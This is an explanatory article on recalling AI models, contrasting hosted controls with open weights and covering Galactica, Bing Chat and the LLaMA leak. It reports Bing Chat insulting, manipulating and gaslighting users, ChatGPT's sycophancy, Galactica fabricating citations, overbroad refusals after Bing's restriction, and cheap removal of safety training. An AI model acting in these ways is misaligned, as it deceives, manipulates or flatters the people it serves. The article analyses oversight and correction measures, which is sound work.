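# Recalling AI models: hosted systems that were pulled back and weights that could not be

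## What it means to recall a hosted model, and why published weights are different

A model recall is an attempt by an AI developer, or by a government acting through one, to withdraw or change a model that people are already using. Developers have pulled back chatbots that invented facts, produced toxic language or flattered users excessively. In June 2026, a US government order led the AI company Anthropic to switch off two of its models for every customer worldwide. Whether a recall can succeed depends mostly on who has copies of the model's weights. If every copy is on servers the developer controls, the developer can change or remove the model within hours. Once other people have copies, through publication or a leak, the developer can only change its own copies and ask others to change theirs.

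### Weights, and who holds them

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines them as the numbers that determine how a model processes an input to generate an output. They are stored as a set of files. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta published in 2023, has about 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive.

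Running a model is called inference. A computer loads the weights into the memory of its graphics chips, splits the user's text into short pieces called tokens, and puts the tokens through a long series of multiplications with the weights. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The weights stay the same throughout, and the user receives only the text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer and train it further.

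A hosted model runs on servers that belong to its developer or to a cloud firm under contract. Users reach it through an app or through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests. A recall has to reach every cloud firm that hosts the model. Anthropic warns cloud customers on its *Model deprecations* page to check which retirement dates apply to them.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has put online for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", though most releases leave out the training data and code. Weights have also leaked to unauthorised people, as Meta's LLaMA weights did in March 2023. A developer has a stronger legal claim over leaked weights than over published ones, but no better technical means of getting the files back.

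Strictly, these labels apply to individual copies of a model, because a company can host a model on its own servers and also publish the weights. If it then shuts down its service, the downloaded copies still work.

### Where a host can intervene

A host's control over a model comes from the route each request takes. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, contains an early catalogue of what a developer can do along that route, from blocking a single user to cutting the data centre's power. Most of the options act at one of five points along it.

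**Accounts.** Each request arrives with an account or an API key, which the server checks before doing anything else. The operator can block one user, a group or everybody, or admit only those on an approved list. This can be very fast. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order reached the company at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, and it announced the same day that it was removing access for all users. However, an operator can target users only as precisely as it can identify them. The order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026), so it disabled the models for Americans too.

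The operator can limit use of a hosted model by capping the number of prompts per hour, the length of a conversation or the amount of earlier text the model takes into account. These caps are settings on a server, so changing one should take minutes or hours. The operator can also exempt some customers. In a scenario that O'Brien and colleagues invented, a company finds that people are misusing its model to run fleets of automated agents, so it restores an old hourly limit for everyone except approved customers in areas such as emergency services and energy.

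**Classifiers** are smaller automated systems that check requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user, and block some of them. Tightening an existing classifier is quick. Training one against a new jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, takes longer because the operator needs examples of the attack and has to check how many harmless requests the new filter would block. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 partly to study jailbreaks, and it admits that many users found the model's safeguards too broad.

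**The system prompt** is a block of standing instructions that the operator's software places before the user's text. The model processes both together, so editing the instructions changes its behaviour without any training. In April 2025, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt because an update had made the model fawn on its users. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared the prompt before and after this fix and found that the older version told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company concluded on a Sunday that something was wrong and changed the prompt late that night. By the company's own account, this removed much of the harm but not all of it, because the updated weights that caused the flattery were still running.

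Last, the operator chooses the **model version**, the set of weights that answers the request. Returning to an earlier set means loading it on a large number of servers while millions of people are using them. OpenAI began its full rollback on the Monday and needed around 24 hours, which it said was to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Releasing a corrected version would normally take much longer, because OpenAI puts each update through further training, automated evaluations, expert testing and a trial on a small share of users. An operator that has kept the old weights can skip most of those steps.

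So the slowest of the five took about a day, at least where a sound earlier version existed. None of them works until somebody notices the problem, and hosts do not see everything. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that API providers have only a narrow view of what their customers' applications do. Some misuse also comes through the host's own features. Researchers have stripped safety training from a closed model by using its developer's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a hosted model further on their own data. Unlike a developer that has published its weights, a host that discovers this can close the account.

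### What a publisher can still do

Once someone downloads a model's weights and runs their own copy, their requests no longer pass through the developer's systems. The account checks, usage limits, system prompt and classifiers ran on the host's servers, and the downloaded copy has them only if the person running it chooses to recreate them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do after release, including monitoring use, revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model, and observe that the developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy.

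Published weights still carry the behaviour learned in training, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but that behaviour can be removed cheaply. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

A publisher that regrets a release can still act, and some of what it does is useful:

- It can delete its own copy. New users then have to look elsewhere, which will put some of them off. A copy on someone's disk needs no connection to the publisher and runs as before.
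- It can ask websites to remove mirrors, the copies that other people have posted. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and ModelScope have real power here, and Tse and colleagues treat them as the main remaining point of control. But a platform can remove only what it stores and can recognise. People also upload derivative models, made by training, compressing or merging the original weights, and the original's use restrictions often do not survive the re-upload.
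- It can change the licence. New terms govern new downloads. Whether they also bind people who accepted the old ones depends on the wording and the jurisdiction, and even a publisher with a good case has to find the user and sue. No licence stops the software from running.
- It can publish a better version. This works when users want the improvement. Tse and colleagues note that a host can roll out a fix to everyone, while an open-weight fix works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it. Someone who values the old version precisely because it lacks a safeguard will keep it.
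- It can warn users. A warning helps careful people, provided that it reaches them, and the publisher generally has no list of who they are.

All of these measures either limit the supply of new copies or rely on the goodwill of people who already have one. The publisher can't alter a file on somebody else's computer without access to that computer, which an ordinary download doesn't provide.

One way to build an off switch into published weights would be to encrypt the parameters and have chips release the decryption key only to authorised users. Tse and colleagues describe early work on this, but nobody has demonstrated it on a frontier model. Watermarks and fingerprints can help trace where a derivative came from, but they do not stop it from running. For now, the outlook for lasting safeguards is poor. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviews the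 methods that closed developers combine (training, content classifiers and enforcement of usage policies) and finds that none gives reliable assurance once people can download and tamper with the weights.

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through commercial hosting services, which can drop a model. If a publisher persuades the main hosts to do so, the effect for ordinary users is close to a recall. But this does little about the actors who most worry Tse and colleagues at the frontier, those with the money and skill to run and retrain the model themselves. Other people don't need to retrain it, because a capable team can remove the safeguards once and upload the result for everyone.

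A developer can publish the weights of a hosted model whenever it likes, but it cannot make them private again.

### Kinds of recall

The word "recall" covers four actions here, and a developer may combine them. A *rollback* replaces a model version with an earlier one, which restores known behaviour but loses whatever the newer version did better. A *withdrawal* ends access, temporarily or permanently. It requires no understanding of the fault, so it is the natural response when nobody yet knows how bad the problem is. A *restriction* keeps the model available for narrower use, for instance with shorter conversations or fewer permitted users. A *patch* changes the model or the filters around it to fix a fault that has already been diagnosed. In its April 2025 response, OpenAI patched the system prompt and then rolled back the model.

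A developer can restore a withdrawn hosted model as long as it keeps the files. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, including those it no longer serves. Its routine retirements also end access, but the company retires old models because the cost of serving models grows roughly in line with their number, and it gives at least 60 days' notice. A recall responds to a real or alleged problem, and customers may get no notice.

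The EU's AI Act uses these terms differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a recall as a measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. It defines a withdrawal as a measure to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, which happens earlier than withdrawal in the sense used here. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that providers restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Returning a product to its provider makes sense for physical goods, but a person who returns a file can keep a copy.

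Withholding a model before release differs from all of these kinds of recall because no products depend on the model yet and no outsider has a copy. The developer gives up revenue, and the public goes without the model's potential benefits. With open weights, the developer can control everyone's access only before release. Tse and colleagues advise suspending release when a model crosses one of their red lines. They concede that if a developer discovers the danger only after publishing, the wider ecosystem has to respond, because the release cannot be undone.

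### Four measures of a recall

Four things make it possible to compare one recall with another.

*Time to detection* runs from the release until the developer recognises the problem. Users or journalists often notice it first, so this time depends as much on how well the company listens to them as on its own testing. The measure works poorly when a government orders a recall and the developer denies that there is a problem, as Anthropic did in June 2026, because the only date available is that of the order.

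*Time to reversal* is the time from that recognition until users no longer get the faulty behaviour. A developer may release a partial fix within hours and a complete one a day later, in which case both times matter. For published weights, reversal may never be complete, since some people will go on running the faulty version.

*What stayed in circulation* is whatever the recall did not reach. For a hosted model, this is mostly its output: screenshots, code, articles and advice that people have already followed. Other developers can still train a new model to imitate that output, a technique called distillation. When published weights are recalled, mirrors and derivative models remain, and they still do everything the original did.

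*The harm from a recall* falls on the developer and its customers. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break the applications customers have built, drive those customers to competitors and, in some industries, cause serious economic harm or loss of life. Customers lose less if another model can do the job about as well. The harm also grows with time. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours in 2016, before anyone had come to depend on it, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to pull a model once many other products rely on it.

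## Meta's Galactica demo, taken offline in November 2022

Galactica was a language model for science that Meta released on November 15, 2022, two weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Meta released both a public website where anyone could type a prompt and the model's weights, which anyone could download. Scientists and journalists posted false, absurd and offensive articles on Twitter that they had generated on the website, and on November 17 Meta closed the website but left the weights online.

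### What Meta promised

Galactica came from the team behind Papers with Code, a London startup that Meta had bought in 2019. Most developers trained large models on general web text, but this team used mainly scientific papers, 48 million of them, along with some code, reference works and databases of proteins and chemical compounds. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) puts the whole collection at 106 billion tokens, compared with at least 300 billion for GPT-3 and for Google's PaLM. The team hoped that carefully chosen text would make up for the smaller quantity, and on scientific tests it largely did. The largest of the five Galactica models scored 20.4% on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, while a PaLM model more than four times its size scored 8.8%.

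Beyond reporting test scores, Taylor and colleagues argued that search engines only point to knowledge and cannot organise it, and that language models would become "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge". According to the launch announcement on Twitter, Galactica could summarise academic literature, solve maths problems and generate wiki articles.

This was a risky promise, because a search engine returns documents that exist, while Galactica generated its answers, including the references, token by token. The developers had wrapped every citation in the training text in special markers, so a user could open a citation marker after a sentence and the model would fill in a plausible author and title. Nothing in the process checked whether the paper was real. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that a model can blend separate facts together, which researchers call hallucination.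 Ross Taylor, who led the project, said in an interview with the researcher Nathan Lambert (Lambert, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*) that the team had raised the demo's "temperature", which makes the software pick less probable tokens more often. This improved the prose but made the citations less accurate.

### What users got it to write

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried the demo on subjects he knew. "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative," he wrote in a Twitter thread that Vice quoted. Some of the references credited real researchers with papers that did not exist. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, read a Galactica article about himself and judged 85% of it incorrect, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022).

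Other people deliberately tried to get harmful output. Tristan Greene, a journalist at The Next Web, got Galactica to write research papers and wiki entries on the benefits of suicide, antisemitism and eating crushed glass, which it recommended as a source of "dietary silicon". The news site Voicebot, in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), collected sillier results, including land squids and a claim that 29 is the highest prime number.

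Meta's filter on the website also drew complaints. Searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" and a request for an article on naked mole rats returned nothing, but the filter let through instructions for a fertiliser bomb.

Much of this happened because Galactica was a base model, which Meta had trained to continue text but had not trained further with human feedback on how to respond to people. Base models have no particular tendency to object to a prompt, so if a user typed a heading for a paper on the health benefits of crushed glass, the most likely continuation was a paper arguing for them.

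The false science seems to me a more serious fault than the text about crushed glass, because a user had to ask for that text, whereas Black was using the demo roughly as Meta had advertised it. Gizmodo reported that Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, had made a similar point to CNET. He said Meta had promoted Galactica as a way to get facts, but it behaved more like a fancy autocomplete. The linguist Emily Bender went further, arguing that language models have no access to truth, only to the patterns of words in their training text. In her view, no amount of testing would have made Galactica suitable for its advertised purpose.

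Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, defended the project, saying that Galactica was a demo and no substitute for thinking, and compared it to a driver-assistance system. He also told Greene that academics and journalists are trained to avoid being fooled, and argued that the misuse people had long feared from language models had largely not happened. The driver-assistance comparison would have been easier to accept if Meta had marketed Galactica that way. Unlike a driver, who can see the road, a student who asks for a literature review often cannot tell which parts of it are invented.

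### Two days online

Meta created the project's code repository on the morning of Tuesday, November 15, and announced the demo the same day. Within hours, users were reporting that it generated racist and inaccurate articles, according to Gizmodo. Meta took the demo down early on Thursday, November 17. Papers with Code thanked people for their feedback and said that it had "paused the demo for now" and that the models remained available to researchers. LeCun was less gracious, writing, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

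Accounts differ on how long the demo lasted. Fortune (2023) gave three days, while the AI researcher Andrew Ng gave two in his newsletter, in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022). Both figures fit the dates, depending on whether one counts the days the demo was up or the time between its opening and closing.

Time to detection is harder to determine. The developers knew before the launch that Galactica invented things, and had put four disclaimers about this on the demo. In the two days it was online, they learned how people would use it and how angry some of them would be. Time to reversal cannot have been longer than those two days, and one decision ended access for every user of the website.

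Meta's explanation for the decision came later and may be incomplete. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that the company took the demo down to make sure people "were not misled into using it", and that it should have published a guide to responsible use with the model. In his interview with Lambert, Taylor hinted at other reasons that would astonish people, but said he was not sure he could discuss them. He gave no details, so it is impossible to judge how much the public criticism influenced the decision.

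### Why the team launched a base model

Taylor gave his account a year after the launch, in a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. He wrote that his team of eight, about a tenth the size of other language-model teams at the time, was "overstretched and lost situational awareness" and released a demo of a base model "without checks". He said they had foreseen the likely criticisms but lost sight of them under the workload.

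The team also wanted the demo to show what scientists would ask a language model, because real questions are useful for training one to follow instructions. In the Lambert interview, Taylor added that language models were not a priority at Meta then, and that a premature demo looked like a quick way for a team of eight to catch up with OpenAI. He acknowledged that they took more risk than they should have.

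Taylor has given two rather different explanations of what went wrong. In the interview, he doubted that a better model would have helped, since Meta still had the reputation it acquired around the 2016 US election. Ng agreed, and noted that Stability AI had released an image generator with few safeguards and met little criticism. In *Scaling to Long Horizons*, a later conference talk (Taylor and Taylor, 2026), Taylor put more weight on training. He said that Galactica and ChatGPT both had strong base models, but that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with human feedback, and he called the contrast a kind of natural experiment.

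Comparing Galactica with ChatGPT is a weak experiment, because the two products also differed in brand, interface and what their makers promised. ChatGPT invented facts too, and OpenAI said so prominently at launch. I suspect that what the makers promised mattered at least as much as the training. Pineau made a similar point when she said that people had treated a research project as a product that would write their papers.

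Meta did not need a worldwide launch to discover these faults. Users found them within hours, so a few dozen invited scientists would probably have found them in a week. Ng recommended limited-access trials of this sort. The team would have collected fewer prompts, but the public demo gave it only two days' worth.

### What happened to the weights

Taylor and colleagues wrote in their paper that they were open-sourcing the model, and the launch tweet included an invitation to "get weights". The model came in five versions, ranging from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. Meta released them under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows people to share and adapt a work for non-commercial purposes. It released the accompanying code under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

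When Papers with Code said that the models were "available for researchers", some readers took this to mean on request. Voicebot reported that interested researchers would have to ask. But the download instructions were public, and the licence limited what people could do with the weights without limiting who could have them. The weights were still easy to get long after the demo closed:

- On November 19, 2022, a member of the Lean community (2022), a group of mathematicians and programmers who use the Lean proof software, posted that the demo was offline and the models were still on GitHub.
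- Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, listed the repository in May 2025 as public and not archived. Its last update was in March 2023, and 276 people or groups had made their own copies of it (forks).
- In July 2026, Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* page still offered the largest version and showed 701 downloads in the previous month. PyPI, the main catalogue of Python software, still had the package for running all five.

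The repository's introductory text changed in one place. An early fork on GitHub has the sentence "A demo is available at galactica.org", and the later version refers readers to the same address for "more information". The instructions for loading the weights are the same in both.

Meta took down the Galactica demo but left the model available to download. The filter and disclaimers were part of the demo website, so the remaining way to use Galactica was less guarded. The download page warns about hallucination and advises against using the models in production without safeguards, but users don't have to read it.

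If Meta had wanted to recall the weights, it would have had to do so almost immediately, because other people soon built on them. A Hugging Face user, jacobthebanana, converted the 6.7-billion-parameter version to another software format and posted the result, about 13 gigabytes, as *galactica-6.7b* under their own account. *LlaSMol* trained a chemistry model on top of the same version, and *SciDFM* (2024) compared another scientific language model with two of the Galactica models two years after the demo closed. If Meta had deleted its copy, new users of Hugging Face's *LlaSMol-Galactica-6.7B* would have had to find a mirror, because that page holds only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that does nothing without the original. The converted copy could have been that mirror, after some work to change the format back.

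### What the withdrawal prevented

Closing the website stopped most casual use, such as homework help, quick literature searches and jokes. The demo needed only a browser, whereas running the weights takes some Python and, for the 6.7-billion-parameter version, a good graphics card. The largest version needs around 240 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Pineau told VentureBeat a year later that she still got a lot of requests for the model, even though anyone could download it. Some of these people may have wanted commercial rights, but others presumably knew Galactica only as a website.

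Meta also spared itself further embarrassment, though the screenshots already on Twitter stayed there.

The withdrawal did little to stop deliberate misuse. Black feared that generated text would slip into real scientific submissions and that researchers would collect citations for papers they never wrote. Anyone planning to fake papers in bulk had a good reason to spend an afternoon installing the software, which would then run without a filter. The withdrawal did reduce accidental misuse, where an honest but hurried author trusts an invented reference, but only for about two weeks. ChatGPT launched on November 30 with its own tendency to invent facts and, according to VentureBeat, had 100 million weekly users within a year. It was less willing than a base model to write whatever a user asked for, so the public did gain some protection from harmful text like the crushed-glass article.

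Critics documented what Galactica could produce, but none identified a published paper that it had corrupted or a person who had acted on its advice. This is only modest evidence that it was harmless, because the demo was open for two days and Black had argued from the start that such text would be hard to detect. The Decoder remarked on November 18 that a flood of AI-written fake news had not yet materialised although similar models were freely available, but it was too early for this to show much. After ChatGPT's release, it became nearly impossible to settle whether Galactica had caused harm, because an invented citation in a 2023 paper is much more likely to have come from a chatbot with millions of users than from Galactica.

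Withdrawing the demo caused little disruption, because no business had had time to build on it and nobody needed notice or a replacement. The team did lose its supply of real scientific questions, which the demo was meant to provide. The outcry also made Meta more cautious for a while. Researchers had to fill in a form to get its next model, LLaMA, and LeCun said this was because of the "vitriol" over Galactica.

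## Microsoft's Bing Chat, restricted in February 2023

Three months after Meta closed the Galactica demo, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Within days, testers were posting screenshots of it insulting them. Microsoft kept the chatbot online but limited each conversation to 5 exchanges, then raised the limit to 30 over the next few months.

### The preview and the long conversations

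Microsoft opened the new Bing as a limited preview on February 7, 2023. The chatbot searched the web and passed the results to an OpenAI language model, which Microsoft later identified in *The new Bing* (2023) as GPT-4. Testers joined a waitlist and signed in with a Microsoft account. The preview resembled the limited-access trial that Andrew Ng had recommended after Galactica, although it was not small. Within a week Microsoft had testers in more than 169 countries, and according to Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?* it aimed to reach millions in the following weeks. Microsoft set no limit on conversation length.

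Many testers used the chatbot for search and liked it. Others had conversations with it, and these produced the strangest replies. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, told The Ringer (2023) that he had spent about two hours with it on Valentine's Day, and his newspaper published the 10,000-word transcript. The chatbot gave its name as Sydney, an internal codename. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* recounts that it wrote about hacking computers and spreading misinformation, then declared its love for Roose and told him, "Actually, you're not happily married."

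Engadget also described a conversation a user posted on Reddit. The chatbot treated the year as 2022, denied that the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* had come out and blamed the user's phone for showing a later date. It ended with, "You have not been a good user. I have been a good chatbot." The chatbot also called Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, short and ugly and compared him to Hitler, according to GBH (2023).

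Roose and O'Brien both knew they were dealing with software and still found its messages disturbing. A lonely or distressed user might have taken them much harder, which was a good reason to act before the preview reached millions of people.

### How quickly Microsoft noticed

By February 14, journalists were asking about hostile replies. A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that the company expected the system to make mistakes during the preview. Microsoft published an explanation of the fault the next day. Going by that date, detection took about eight days from launch.

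Microsoft may have had an earlier warning. On November 23, 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on the company's support forum about a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney. Gupta wrote that it had turned rude after being compared with a robot, and quoted it as replying, "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *You are irrelevant and doomed*, could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but noted that they closely resembled Bing Chat's later ones. Microsoft said that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models, which it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

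Gary Marcus, who had also criticised Galactica, took the complaint as evidence that Microsoft had known about the behaviour and launched anyway. Ben Schmidt, the data specialist who spotted the post, noticed that the Microsoft representative answering it seemed to have no idea what was going on. This suggests instead that the complaint never reached anyone who could act on it. If the replies were genuine, a report of the problem had been on Microsoft's website for eleven weeks when the preview opened.

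Microsoft maintained that only public testing could have revealed the fault, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". The claim has some merit, since employees testing a search engine tend to ask it search questions, and Microsoft admitted that it had not fully foreseen people using the chatbot for entertainment. But a tester can ask fifteen questions in an afternoon. By April, Microsoft was describing an automated system in which a model played the user in simulated conversations with Bing, and the company could have let some of those run long.

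### Why a cap on length could help

On February 15, Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing. It wrote that in conversations of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit its "designed tone". Microsoft suggested this happened because very long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the tone of the messages it received.

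Both causes make sense given how a chatbot handles a conversation. The model remembered nothing between replies, so Bing's software gave it each new message along with the recent conversation, the top search results and the system prompt. By the sixteenth question, the input could include fifteen earlier questions and answers. The model sometimes could not distinguish the user's questions from the search results or its own earlier answers, according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*. Hostility could build up in a similar way, because a quarrel in the input makes another angry reply more likely, and that reply becomes part of the next input.

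On February 17, Microsoft limited testers to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day. A turn was one question from the user and one reply. After the fifth turn, the tester had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier text. The model could still produce a tirade, but it no longer received the long inputs that had tended to set one off. Retraining it to stay polite through a long conversation would have taken much longer and might have introduced new faults. Unlike OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025, the limits did not require a sound earlier version of the model.

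The cap was strict, at a third of the session length at which Microsoft had reported problems. Some margin was sensible, because Microsoft's diagnosis was only two days old and did not explain every case. The Avatar argument, for example, began when the chatbot got the date wrong, which a model can do in its first reply.

The effect of the cap alone is hard to judge because Microsoft made another change at the same time. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* lists three restrictions that testers noticed that Friday: the daily limit, the limit per conversation and a ban on discussing Bing's AI itself. Microsoft's announcement mentioned only the first two.

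Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, later claimed in an interview for CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT* that the company had fixed the problem in 24 hours. He was probably counting from the publication of Roose's transcript. Microsoft had described the fault on February 15 and capped conversations on February 17, so the reversal was still quick but took closer to two days.

### What the cap cost users

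Microsoft argued that few people would notice the cap, because most testers found their answer within 5 turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure is not much use for judging a limit of 5 turns. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) reports an earlier statement by a Microsoft spokesperson that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. The cap would therefore have cut short at least about a tenth of conversations, since 15 messages is more than 7 turns even if Microsoft counted the chatbot's replies as messages.

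Ordinary Bing searches also counted towards the daily total at first, so a tester could use up the allowance without chatting much.

The refusals probably annoyed people more. The chatbot now answered "personal" questions by saying that it preferred not to continue the conversation. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* found that this covered "How are you?" and "What is Bing Chat?" as well as "Who is Sydney?". A crude rule against self-discussion blocks an innocent question about the product along with Roose's. Windows Latest (2023) tested the chatbot and found that it had also stopped making questionnaires, a harmless and useful feature. Lesley Stahl, who interviewed Smith for CBS, had tried Bing before and after the changes and told him, "It was loads of fun," and "now it's not fun."

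Still, these drawbacks were minor. The product was ten days old, few people could have come to depend on it, and anyone who wanted a long conversation could use ChatGPT.

### Raising the limit again

Microsoft began to relax the cap after four days. In a post on February 21, it acknowledged that many testers wanted longer chats back, raised the limits to 6 turns per conversation and 60 per day, and said it planned to allow 100 a day. Microsoft managers announced most of the later increases on Twitter, and technology sites covered them in articles such as Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. Yusuf Mehdi, the executive in charge of search, attributed the March 8 increase to his engineers' "steady progress" on quality, according to Digital Trends (2023).

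| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | no limit | no limit | gHacks |
| February 17 | 5 | 50 | Microsoft |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 | Microsoft |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 | Neowin |
| March 4 | 8 | 100 | Neowin |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 | Digital Trends |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 | Windows Central |
| Later in March | 20 | 200 | gHacks |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 | Neowin |

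At the same time, Microsoft was changing the underlying system. According to gHacks, its engineers added tags that helped the model keep track of who had said what, which addressed the first of the two causes. In early March, Microsoft let users choose between precise, balanced and creative replies. It also reversed some behaviour that had "unnecessarily constrained responses" or made them seem defensive, effectively admitting that the first restrictions went too far.

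By mid-March the limit had reached 15 turns, the length at which Microsoft had first said the problems began, and by June it was 30. Microsoft probably would not have kept raising the limit if hostile replies had returned in large numbers. But its announcements did not say how often such replies occurred at each limit, so outsiders could not check Mehdi's claim that quality was improving.

Microsoft could treat each increase as a trial. When it raised the limit from 15 turns to 20, a manager wrote that the company was testing the change over the weekend "to see how things go", and it could have returned to 15 that Monday. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* reports that the limit dropped from 8 to 6 by accident in early March and that Microsoft restored it about a day later.

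Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016, and Meta had withdrawn the Galactica demo, but Microsoft restricted Bing Chat and kept it running. Testers could still use the searches and short chats that most of them wanted, and Microsoft continued to learn from that use while its engineers worked on the fault. Meta could not restrict the copies of Galactica that people had downloaded.

Whether a length limit works depends on the fault. Bing's hostility grew with the length of a conversation, which a server can easily measure. Galactica invented references in its first answer, so a length limit would not have helped. A partial restriction also makes sense only when the operator can tolerate some remaining failures. A few more rude messages from Bing in February 2023 were tolerable, but an operator worried that a model could help somebody build a weapon would have much less reason to leave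 it running with a five-turn limit.

### What the cap left unfixed

The cap did not remove the model's tendency to copy a user's tone. In April, Microsoft was still evaluating other ways to deal with what it called "conversational drift".

The restriction also did nothing about false answers, which Futurism expected to be a much harder problem. Microsoft acknowledged in April that the chatbot could still add claims that were not in the web pages it summarised, especially in answers involving calculations, financial results, dates or prices. It advised users to check the linked sources. Smith told CBS that accuracy was improving every week. During the same programme, Bing deflected a question about making a bomb with the "fun fact" that penguin urine makes up 3% of the ice in Antarctic glaciers, which CBS found to be false because penguins do not urinate.

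## The LLaMA weights, leaked in March 2023

After the row over Galactica, Meta announced its next language model, LLaMA, on February 24, 2023, and gave it only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, where anyone could download them. Meta switched off a download link on its own servers and sent copyright complaints to websites, but it never recovered the leaked copies.

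### What Meta planned

LLaMA came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (weights). The 13-billion version outperformed GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, according to *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on the models. The largest was competitive with Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Because the models were small, people could run them on cheaper hardware. At two bytes per weight, the smallest version takes up about 14 gigabytes and the largest about 130.

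In its announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta argued that few researchers had the computing power to study large language models, and that this had held back work on bias, toxic output and misinformation. It offered LLaMA under a non-commercial licence to academics, industrial laboratories and people in government and civil society, and decided on applications case by case. Meta said it chose these terms "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

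Granting access by application was stricter than the Galactica release but much looser than hosting the model. Approved applicants received the weights, so Meta had to trust all of them to keep the files private.

### The first days of the leak

According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023), a user called llamanon posted a torrent, or file-sharing download, of the 7- and 65-billion-parameter versions in a 4chan thread about chatbots. The article dates the post to Thursday evening, India time, which would be March 2. Most reports, including Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, date it to Friday, March 3.

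Some people then tried to get Meta to advertise the torrent. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* describes a pull request, a proposed change to a project's files, in which someone asked Meta to add the torrent link to its own GitHub repository. Tech Newsday reported a second pull request, for other weights. Meta could reject both, but anyone can see pull requests on a public repository, so the proposals themselves could lead people to the files.

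Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, was downloading LLaMA by torrent. The download was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the link that Meta had sent to the person who leaked the model, and it still worked. Presser used it to download LLaMA from Meta's servers in about half an hour and shared the link on Twitter. He described the method in an interview with The Verge on March 6 and posted the transcript on GitHub under the username shawwn.

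Meta switched the link off within two hours. It could fully reverse only this part of the leak, because the files behind the link were on its own computers. Presser then spent 90 minutes copying the weights to a Cloudflare storage service, which does not charge for outgoing data, and changing his download script to fetch them from there. His announcement got more than 140,000 views, and he assumed thousands of people had downloaded the model.

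Presser also thought that Meta could identify the leaker, since it had probably generated a separate link for each applicant. Meta refused to discuss the leak's origin with The Verge. Finding the leaker would have given Meta someone to sue, but it would not have removed any copies. For The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, machine learning engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched.

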